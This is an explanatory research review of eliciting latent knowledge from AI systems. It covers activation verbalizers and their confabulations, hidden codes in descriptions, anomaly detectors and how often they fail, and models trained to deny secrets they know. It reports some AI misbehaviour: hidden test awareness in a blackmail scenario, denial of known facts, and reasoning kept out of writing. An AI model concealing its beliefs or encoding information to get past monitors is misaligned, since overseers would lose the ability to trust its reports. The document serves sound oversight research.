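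Nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief. Pushing the model's activations towards "this is a test" made the descriptions mention tests more often, and pushing them the other way had the opposite effect. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic never increased the measured awareness and tended to reduce it. But in a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the descriptions showed it, and even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. The grader also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, though a model could recognise the format of a problem without drawing any conclusion about who is watching.

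### How much of a description is true?

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, a September 2026 preprint by Lek, Xia and colleagues, checked descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text the target model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half of the words.

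Yet the descriptions were informative. Another model, which saw only the description, picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests how a description can be informative while getting details wrong. The text, about a singer, said "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then the last name as "Scott Gellell". Every name is wrong, but a reader still learns that the sentence gives the real name behind a stage name, and "Gellell" ends like "Grizzell".

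Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had warned about such inventions. They found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring points were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their autoencoders trained, even though removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. Lek and colleagues reran the training on three open models and found that the problem got worse. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but an index combining false claims with writing defects also rose. The correlation between reconstruction and this index was between 0.78 and 0.96.

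Both groups checked claims against the text rather than the activation. When Claude mistook an English speaker for a Russian, a description that reported this was right about the model, but this check would have counted it as unsupported by the message. Some of the claims in Lek and colleagues' count may also be right about the model, though an invented surname probably isn't. The most important claims are about what the model has concluded, and there is no text to check those against.

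### The same score from false statements

The warm start teaches the verbalizer what a description should look like. A July 2026 experiment, which Lek and colleagues discuss, tested how much the result depends on the warm start. It used Anthropic's published training code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

In the main comparison, one autoencoder had the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, the researchers told Claude to work out what the model might be thinking and then write related nonsense in which every statement was false. For example, for an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Both autoencoders went through the same reinforcement learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each claim in their descriptions of 1,000 new texts was true.

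| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variation explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started with false claims eventually reconstructed activations nearly as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were still false. The ordinary autoencoder's claims became less accurate as its reconstruction score improved.

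This is the problem of the scrambled dictionary in a system that researchers have actually trained. Suppose a fixed rule π replaces every description with a different one, and no two descriptions get the same replacement. A verbalizer could write π(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor could undo the replacement before rebuilding the activation:

ĥ(π⁻¹(π(z))) = ĥ(z)

If the verbalizer always writes about dogs when the text is about baking, and the reconstructor has learned this, the reward is the same as if the verbalizer had written about baking. The reward can favour descriptions that carry more information, but it can't determine what the words in them mean. Their meaning comes from the warm start, the penalty for drifting away from it, and whatever the copied models had already learned about language.

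The experiment doesn't show that a verbalizer could be trained to use an arbitrary code. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word is especially important for reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of Claude's summaries, which is about the last word, explained 67% of the variation. The judge scored whole claims, so a claim that quoted the right word but said something false about it counted as false. The false descriptions therefore still contained some true information. The penalty on drifting may also have kept the second verbalizer close to the false descriptions it started with. The model and the training data were small, and even the ordinary autoencoder's claims were true much less often than those of Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, for which 64% of claims about themes and 24% of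 claims about details were true. Anthropic's autoencoder nevertheless explained less of the variation (61%), so an autoencoder that explains more of the variation doesn't necessarily produce truer descriptions.

Reinforcement learning did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, every summary in the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first eighth of reinforcement learning. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without giving the reconstructor any information. A false statement that varies with the activation does help the reconstructor, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

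### A reward for narrowing the possibilities

Lek and colleagues think the problem is partly that the usual reward ignores some of the information in a description. They propose a different reward, called Flow-NLA.

Suppose an activation can point in one of four directions, north, south, east or west, with equal probability. A description that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and the average of east and west is zero. Whatever direction u it chooses, its expected squared error is

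½‖east − u‖² + ½‖west − u‖² = 2

The error would have been the same with no description, so a true and useful statement does not improve the verbalizer's score. In general, the best possible score depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description.

In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and must use the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about midway between east and north, the description "east or west" rules out north and reduces the error. Averaging the error over many noise levels rewards any description that narrows down the possible activations.

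| Claims unsupported or contradicted | Usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions also had fewer writing defects and remained about as useful for most predictions. This is progress, but well over half the claims are still unsupported. The new reward is also no better than the old one at determining what words mean. Consistently replacing each description z with another, π(z), leaves both rewards unchanged, because the possibilities that fit π(z) are the ones that used to fit z. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favor unsupported wording.

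### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether verbalizers report anything that is available only from the target's activations. It tests two methods that predate autoencoders, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA and an untrained one called Patchscopes, in 8-billion-parameter models.

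In a common test, the target reads a phrase mentioning, say, a country, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency. The trained verbalizer for Llama 3.1 averaged 64%, and so did the same model when given the text instead of the activations. So a verbalizer could pass the test by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target on their biographies. Neither verbalizer answered any questions about them correctly. They then taught only the verbalizers about invented people. A faithful translation would have contained no answers, but the verbalizers got between 12% and 50% right, depending on the question. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the rest must have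 come from the verbalizers.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the test. For the open models, their oracles correctly answered about 14% of questions about invented people, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the oracles answered 35% correctly. The open target models themselves answered over 80% of the open-ended questions correctly but barely beat chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The activations may not have held the facts in any readily usable form.

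The secret-word game gives stronger evidence that verbalizers can read what only the target knows. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 trials each. The oracles had no training on the secrets, and random guessing from the list would be right 5% of the time. The oracles named the word in 22–43% of trials when they answered freely. Choosing whichever of the 20 words an oracle gave the highest probability was right in 53–65%. Most of the wrong free answers were generic, such as "secret" or "password". The oracles had often picked up more from the activations than their written answers showed, so these verbalizers have something like latent knowledge of their own.

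Training had given the target a fact that the oracle lacked, but each secret was an ordinary word, so both models already had the concept. In this respect the game is easier than ontology identification.

### Can a verbalizer's confidence be trusted?

If a verbalizer is often wrong, its users need to know when to believe it. Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings were useless because the oracle for Gemma-2-9B almost always answered 100, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

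Other measures worked better. One was to ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and count how often the most common answer came up. At the default setting, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 72–89% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probabilities over the list of 20 words did best, at 92–96%.

The SmartVault's owner could use the better method, because her question has only two possible answers. But an oracle might be consistently and confidently wrong about hidden thefts, since agreement among 20 answers shows only that it translates the activation consistently. Choosing from a list also produces an answer even when nothing in the activation corresponds to either option. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of candidates and no known examples, which Torrielli and colleagues call the hardest case and the most important one for auditing.

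### The words a model is ready to say

Verbalizers are themselves large networks that nobody fully understands. Another approach gets words from a model's activations without using a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., Anthropic, July 2026) looks for the representations that a model is ready to put into words, and calls them the J-space.

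The J in J-space stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the researchers' Jacobian lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that each pattern in the J-space corresponds to a particular word, even if the model isn't about to say it. For example, the model can use an active "France" pattern to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

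In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the J-space with a theory of consciousness and locate it in a band of intermediate layers. The J-space matters for eliciting knowledge mainly because of what it does. Anthropic reports that its patterns carry steps of the model's reasoning, even though they are smaller than the model's other representations. When researchers prevented the model from using these patterns, it still conversed normally but could no longer do the more demanding kinds of thinking.

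This is closer to latent knowledge than what most probes find, because the lens selects representations by their effect on the output. If a model works something out and uses it in later steps without writing it down, the J-space is a sensible place to look for it. But Anthropic found that the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including producing fluent text and recalling simple facts, so knowledge that a model uses only in those ways would not show up there.

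A method that gives one word per pattern will also miss anything that has no word, as in ontology mismatch. A property of transistors that people have never named might appear as a scatter of loosely related words or not appear at all. Even familiar words leave out how things are related. "Thief", "diamond" and "vault" could all be active whether the thief took the diamond or failed to. Because the lens averages over many contexts, a pattern that affects the output only during a rare kind of attack could have an average effect close to zero.

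Full sentences can express relations, and a verbalizer could use them to describe an unnamed property indirectly, though it is uncertain whether it would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model trained to respond to a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations.

### Could a verbalizer be a human simulator?

The warm start comes close to training a human simulator. Claude writes the warm-start summaries from the text without seeing the activations, so the verbalizer learns to write what a well-informed reader of the text would write. It can do this by recovering the text from the activation and then describing it. Li and colleagues showed that this is feasible by training a separate model to reconstruct the text from all of a layer's activations, then answering questions from the reconstruction alone. On several kinds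 of question, this did as well as the verbalizer. A human simulator for the SmartVault works the same way, but with footage instead of text.

Some verbalizers do more than this. In the secret-word game, a target hiding "moon" receives the same prompts as one hiding "gold". An oracle that only simulated a reader of those prompts would give the same answers for both, and could do no better than chance over all 20 words. The oracles did much better. The early references to Russian are also harder to explain by simulation.

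Training for reconstruction also pushes an autoencoder to go beyond the reader's account, as ARC's prize entrants had hoped. If the predictor has represented a hidden theft, omitting it from the description makes the reconstruction worse.

The incentive may be weak, however. If the theft accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, mentioning it can raise the share explained by at most 0.01, and the description may not have room for every detail that would help as much. ARC's objection applies too, because the verbalizer can convey the theft without reporting it, for instance through a false detail about the pedestal that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Those changes would disrupt a code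 that depended on the choice of words, but a code that used the false detail about the pedestal would survive, because the detail would still be in the description.

The SmartVault's predictor produces video, so a copy of it can't write sentences. Its owner would have to connect it to a language model and supply descriptions for the warm start. If a theft isn't visible in the footage, the people writing those descriptions would say that the diamond is still on its pedestal.

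## Can the translation be avoided?

Probes, circuits and verbalizers all look for a translation after the predictor has been trained. Developers could instead train the predictor to do part of its reasoning in human concepts, which would leave less to translate. Or they could leave its variables uninterpreted and check only whether its prediction that the sensors will show a safe diamond has the same cause as usual.

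### Routing thought through a model of a person

One prize-winning entry in ARC's 2022 round split the AI in two. The first half works out what is happening in the vault. The second half produces the video forecast, but it can't see the first half's activations and has to ask questions in ordinary language. Honest answers improve the forecast, because if the first half answers as a person would, it leaves out whatever people miss, and the forecast gets worse whenever hidden tampering affects it. The first half could still hide a code in its wording, as in the other prize entries. More crudely, the second half could ask for the original footage and plan, then do all the work itself. Penalties on long or unnatural answers would discourage both, but strict penalties would also keep out details that the forecast needs.

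A more elaborate design puts a simulated person inside the predictor. It assumes developers already have a good model of human reasoning, in the form of a Bayes net, and freeze it so that training can't change it. They train an encoder, which turns the predictor's state into human beliefs, and a decoder, which turns the results of the simulated person's reasoning back into the predictor's variables. A reporter reads the simulated person's beliefs and answers questions.

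Suppose the predictor has 90 steps to make a forecast. It works alone for 30 steps, the imitated human reasons for the next 30, and the predictor finishes the forecast in the last 30. The encoder then writes the final state into the imitated human again so that the reporter can answer questions. The reporter only has to learn which of the imitated human's beliefs each question is about, which is much easier than translating from the predictor directly.

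In ARC's original setup, the reporter has no effect on the forecast, so simulating a human doesn't make the forecast worse. Here the reporter does affect the forecast. An encoder that filled in what a viewer would believe would waste 30 of the 90 steps, because the imitated human would only repeat a viewer's reasoning about the footage. An encoder that reported the theft would get 30 steps of useful reasoning. Training for accurate forecasts therefore favours honesty, unless the predictor can forecast perfectly in 60 steps without the help.

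The encoder might also be honest during the forecast and simulate a viewer only for the final report. To prevent this, developers could randomize when each handover happens and how long the imitated human reasons, and let the human reason for a few more steps before the reporter reads the human's beliefs. The encoder then couldn't distinguish a handover during the forecast from the one for the final report.

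These measures don't force the human's variables to keep their meanings. The encoder could work out what several extra cameras would show if the vault had them, and give the imitated human those pictures. In training, the pictures would be accurate and would help the human reason, so the forecasts and the answers would both be good. But in some thefts the imaginary cameras would also show the diamond in place, and the imitated human would believe it was safe. The encoder could also give the imitated human slightly false beliefs to cancel out a human bias, or use variables that no training question depends on as scratch space for the AI's own calculations. Both would improve the forecast but change what the human's variables stand for.

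The other difficulty is that time spent in the human model makes the forecast worse, because a strong predictor presumably reasons about the vault more efficiently than a model of a person does. Developers could recover much of the loss by training with handovers of every length, including none, and then using the imitated human only for the final report. But a predictor that has to be ready to hand over its work might keep that work in a form that is easy to hand over, and never learn the methods that would make it better than people. For example, if an attack relies on a property of transistors that people haven't named, the predictor has to leave that property out of what it hands over or misrepresent it as something a person would recognise.

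### Reasoning in words

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer already have a partial bottleneck of this kind. One pass through the network allows only a fixed number of steps. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so part of its computation is written in words that people can read.

Written reasoning is a loose bottleneck because the model still does a lot of computation in its activations between one word and the next. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out a cosine backwards from a hint, and Claude's activations showed signs of test awareness that it never wrote down. Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model could not reach the answer without it. Even then, if developers reward reasoning that looks good to a reader, they train the model to write what a reader would expect, much as ARC's labels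 can train a reporter to be a human simulator.

### Why do the sensors agree?

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a plan that doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's variables. The owner collects scenes in which she is confident that nobody tampered with anything, and an algorithm explains why the predictor makes its forecasts in those scenes. When the predictor later forecasts a safe-looking diamond, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation applies.

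Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In 900 of 1,000 trusted scenes, the diamond stays where it is, and the predictor correctly forecasts that both sensors will register it. In the other 100, a thief takes it openly and neither sensor registers it. If the two forecasts were unrelated, they would both show the diamond in 81% of scenes (0.9 × 0.9). They both show it in 90%, so something inside the predictor makes them agree. In a simple predictor, it might be a variable for a solid object that stays put. In a predictor that models physics, it might be a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light into the camera and presses on the plate.

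ARC calls this mechanism the normal reason. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the original atoms are no longer there to explain it. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here someone planned a huge disturbance to leave no trace.

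Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it can flag a harmless scene that looks strange and miss a well-planned theft that looks ordinary. ARC wants to detect unusual processing instead. The algorithm can compare processing in two scenes without an interpretation of any variable, so nobody has to find "diamond" among the predictor's concepts, and the mechanism could involve something with no human name. The owner needs human concepts only to choose her sensors and trusted scenes. She learns less than she would from a translation, because she finds out that something is abnormal but not what happened.

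### Sorting the reasons

A real predictor might have thousands of reasons to forecast agreement. Even trusted scenes may involve a small chance of tampering, so the best explanation of the trusted data may include tampering as one of its mechanisms. ARC therefore proposes dividing the agreement among the mechanisms that produce it. The shares below are invented.

| Mechanism | Share of the agreement in trusted scenes | Verdict on a new plan that relies on it |
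|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 95% | normal |
| A locked door stops the thief | 4.97% | normal |
| A trapdoor catches the thief | 0.02% | suspect |
| The thief tampers with both sensors | 0.01% | suspect |

The owner sees the shares but not the names. She does know her trusted scenes well enough to say that tampering explains at most a small fraction ε of the agreement, and she sets ε at 0.1%. A set S of mechanisms could then be the complete set of good ones if

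total share of the mechanisms in S ≥ 1 − ε

For each new plan, the algorithm finds the qualifying set that explains the least of the agreement, and the owner rejects the plan if that set explains too little. The first two mechanisms together account for 99.97%, so they qualify on their own. They explain none of the agreement on a plan that relies on tampering, so the owner rejects it. Without the locked door, the other mechanisms account for only 95.03%, so every qualifying set includes the door, and a plan that relies on it passes.

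The method's most serious drawback is that it flags harmless novelty, such as the trapdoor. Lowering ε to 0.015% would stop it from flagging the trapdoor, because the other three mechanisms account for only 99.98% and would no longer qualify without it. Tampering would still be flagged. But if ε fell below 0.01%, tampering would pass as well, and the owner is unlikely to know the rate of tampering that precisely. No value of ε would stop the method from flagging a defence that never appeared in the trusted scenes. ARC acknowledges that its method may flag a clever new defence as readily as sensor tampering. It expects an AI restricted in this way could still do some things better than people, as long as the reason the diamond appears on camera stays the same.

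ARC's suggested remedy relies on having two sensors. If the trapdoor works, the diamond stays in place, which accounts for both readings. A thief who tampers has to deal with each sensor. ARC would therefore require an explanation to account for each reading in the new plan, then check how much of the agreement between the readings it must also explain as a result. With the trapdoor, explaining the camera's picture means including the link from the trapdoor to the diamond. The link from the diamond to both sensors is already there from the trusted scenes, so the agreement follows. With tampering, one link from the thief to the camera and another to the plate can account for the readings separately and leave their agreement unexplained. ARC did not work this out in full, and it thinks the problem can't be fixed with only one sensor.

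A replica of the right weight is harder to exclude, because it is a single object that affects both sensors. If the explanation is only "an object that looks and weighs like this is on the plate", it covers the diamond and the replica equally well. ARC's argument about atoms excludes the replica only if the explanation includes how the object came to be there. But as an explanation includes more history, a larger number of harmless changes will break it. If the owner had someone clean the diamond and put it back, that might count as an abnormal reason too.

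### What counts as an explanation

The whole plan depends on a notion of explanation that ARC was still trying to define in 2022. ARC wants a heuristic estimate that starts from simple assumptions about the network and changes when someone points out structure that those assumptions missed. The most important assumption is that two quantities are independent unless there is a known connection between them. Such an estimate is weaker than a proof, but nobody expects to prove from a complex predictor's weights that diamonds stay where people put them.

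ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the system shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, while estimating the probability of the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. A heuristic estimator could reach the same probability by presuming that the three conditions are independent. Unlike a proof, it would not rule out in advance a single fault that triggers all three. If someone found such a fault, the estimate would have to be revised, and the probability could be as high as one in a million.

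ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, a word it has not formally defined. Informally, the estimate may not rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. An estimate based on sampling would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the analysis has given no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. A higher estimate would require an explanation of what in the network makes the output 1. This requirement matters for a model that behaves well in every test but has some mechanism for behaving differently elsewhere.

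People have to read and label an attribution graph, but only an algorithm has to read one of ARC's explanations. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss, so researchers can measure progress by checking the estimate's error and how much compute it took. But anomaly detection also requires knowing which mechanism made the sensors agree in a particular plan, and an accurate estimate of how often they agree doesn't by itself determine that.

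Such explanations may also take too much computation to find. ARC hopes to build them during training, with an algorithm that adds to the explanation as each update adds structure to the network. The algorithm could require as much computation as the training itself, far more than ARC allowed in its original statement of ELK, but ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. In a personal overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers explains why it might not be enough to study the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with its inputs. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights in the same way, the only chance to see it would be while training was creating it.

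ARC's executive director estimates in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever networks do, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the networks. In 2022, ARC argued that where its search for explanations failed, other approaches to ELK would probably fail too, because gradient descent couldn't learn the direct translator in those cases even with correct labels.

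### Anomaly detectors in practice

Experiments so far have used much simpler methods than ARC's plan calls for. An early test was the measurement-tampering benchmark that Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and others published in 2023. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe it as a set of generated stories with questions, each of which has a true answer and a "measurement" that may be wrong. Researchers get a trusted set in which the measurements match the truth and must detect false measurements in a test set. The task resembles the SmartVault's, except that the researchers have the true answers.

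Johnston and colleagues, working with EleutherAI, tested detectors on quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a flawed rule for Bob. They gave the detectors easy questions from Alice's prompts as trusted data, then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob's prompts among hard questions. One of the simplest detectors measured how far a prompt's activations were from the average for trusted prompts, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction.

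According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier detector averaged an AUC of 0.95 on this kind of task, but it could have succeeded just by detecting the name "Bob". The researchers therefore introduced several names of each type and tested on names that were absent from the trusted data. On Mistral 7B, the best detector using only trusted data then averaged 0.87. One that could also use unlabelled test prompts averaged 0.94, and 0.93 on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer. The 0.93 result is encouraging because the owner also needs to distinguish two cases in which the output is the same but the reason for it differs.

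The results on Llama 3.1 8B were much less encouraging. For each of three tasks, the table gives the average AUC over all of Johnston and colleagues' detectors and the best AUC.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

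Llama had failed to learn Bob's rule on three other tasks, so the detectors had nothing to find there. But it did learn the rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging, because a model could develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

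The simple detectors did well mainly when the activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts were far apart, so they were detecting unusual activations, which a harmless new topic could also produce. The researchers also tried methods closer to ARC's idea, which estimate how much each attention head contributes to the answer and look for unusual patterns of contributions. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently did better than detectors that used only activations. These failures suggest that simpler substitutes for an explanation of the model's normal behaviour won't be reliable enough for the vault. They don't refute ARC's plan, because none of the detectors had such an explanation to check new cases against.

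### Estimating without sampling

Since 2025, ARC has worked mostly on estimating what a network does on average without running it on samples. ARC conjectures that, given the right explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling for the same amount of computation. This gives ARC a concrete test of whether it understands a network.

The clearest success is with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study MLPs with random weights and random inputs. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. To keep the calculation manageable, they describe the distribution by its averages, the correlations between pairs of neurons, and a limited number of more complicated relationships among several neurons. The method uses the weights of one particular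 network, so it describes that network rather than random networks in general.

With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run in practice, because nobody has optimised it for real hardware.

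The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, an event with a probability of one in 570,000 would almost never appear, and sampling does worse than guessing zero. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of less than 30% at that probability. If the method worked on a trained predictor, developers could notice a rare kind of failure without seeing an example, and train the model to avoid it.

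Random networks haven't learned anything, however, so they have no knowledge to elicit. Training creates the kind of complicated relationships among many neurons that the method leaves out. ARC hopes to supply the missing structure as advice to the estimator, but the researcher who wrote the personal overview says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. On trained language models, the evidence favours a form of sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways of estimating how often a model would produce a given rare token. Importance sampling, which chooses inputs that are likely to produce the token and then corrects for having chosen them, did best. Methods that extrapolated from the activations also did better than plain sampling.

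Anomaly detection itself is now a minor part of ARC's research, and most of the effort goes into explaining why a model gets a low loss at all. The same researcher writes that nobody has stated anomaly detection as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he can't say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic about it.

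## How would anyone know that a tool had found the model's own belief?

An owner who cannot avoid translation has to decide whether to trust a tool's reports. She can check most of them against the right answer, but when no person could detect a theft, nobody can give her the right answer.

Economists have a way to get honest forecasts from people. Under the Brier scoring rule, someone who announces a probability x for an event receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, she expects to receive

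p × [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − x²)

This is largest when x = p, so she does best by announcing what she believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can pay a language model and that it might not care about money. Training rewards are the nearest equivalent, but they have the same problem as ARC's labels. If people judge whether a theft happened, the model gets the most reward by reporting the probability that people will say it did.

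### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four standards for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where people know the answer and expect the model to know it too.
- Coherence: the state roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
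- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as one would rely on a belief, to produce its output.

Suppose the SmartVault predictor has one state that tracks whether the diamond is in the room and another that tracks what a viewer would conclude. The standards do not separate these two states very well.

| Standard | State that tracks the diamond | State that tracks a viewer's opinion | Does it separate them? |
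|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right wherever people can check | right wherever people can check | no |
| Coherence | coherent | coherent if the viewer is | rarely |
| Uniformity | may vary between kinds of scene | may be the same in every scene | perhaps in the wrong direction |
| Use | affects the pedestal in the forecast | affects how people in the forecast behave | yes, with the right edit |

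Accuracy can't show that a tool has found the model's own belief, because the test can include only settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out claims about string theory and free will, and a hidden theft would have to be left out for the same reason. On the questions that remain, "true" and "accepted by scientists" almost always coincide. Even on settled questions, a high score can mislead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Chereddy trained a probe to distinguish activations for a bowling strike from those for a gutter ball, and it scored 100% from the first layer, apparently by picking up superficial differences between the two clips.

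Nobody needs to know the answers to test for coherence, but many properties besides truth would pass, as Farquhar and colleagues argued about contrast-consistent search. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "believed by most Westerners". A strict test could sometimes catch that one, because majority opinions can be inconsistent. Suppose one viewer thinks the camera works and the diamond is there, another thinks the camera works but the diamond is gone, and a third thinks the camera is broken but the diamond is there. Most of them believe that the camera works, and most believe that the diamond is there, but only one believes both. A single sensible viewer's opinions would not have this inconsistency for the test to catch.

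Uniformity could even favour the wrong state, because the predictor might track a diamond on a pedestal differently from one in a moving pack, yet use the same model of the viewer in both cases. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the uniformity standard on practical grounds, because a state that must be read differently for each subject can't help with subjects where people don't have the answers. They accept that a model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense.

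The remaining criterion is whether the model uses the state to produce its output, which researchers can test by editing the state. Suppose a scene shows the diamond in clear view and a guard in the room. If researchers change the state that tracks the diamond to "gone", the forecast should show an empty pedestal. If they instead change the state that tracks the guard's opinion to "gone", the forecast should still show the diamond, but the guard should raise the alarm. The test works only if researchers know which part of the output a belief should affect. For a language model, they often don't, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, because a model would use the same true belief very differently to inform people than to deceive them.

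The edit also fails to rule out a state that tracks only the light in front of the lens, since changing that state would also make the forecast show an empty pedestal. A better test uses the scene where the thief's fake screen later rips. Changing the diamond's state from "gone" to "present" should not affect the forecast until the screen rips, when the forecast should show a diamond, whereas changing the light's state should alter the picture at once. This comes closer than any other test of the four standards to showing that a state represents the diamond itself. It still depends on the assumption that the predictor uses the same state for thefts that leave no trace.

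### Models that keep a known secret

Researchers can also train a model to conceal a fact that they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying they knew it. One gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction was. The third gives answers that suit a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as the original models with the secret in their prompts, so the trained models had learned it.

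A smaller language model acted as auditor, receiving the output of one elicitation method at a time and trying to guess the secret. The black-box methods used only the inputs and outputs of the model with the secret. In one, researchers started that model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. In another, they had it write the user's next message, in which the user guesses the secret. The white-box methods read the model's activations. One used sparse autoencoder features, and another, the logit lens, applied the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to find which words they made most likely.

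The white-box methods consistently helped the auditor, but the black-box methods that wrote the start of the model's answer helped more. The model could already state what it knew, so the auditor only had to get past its habit of denial. This is useful for auditing language models, but the SmartVault's predictor doesn't produce sentences about the diamond that an auditor could start for it.

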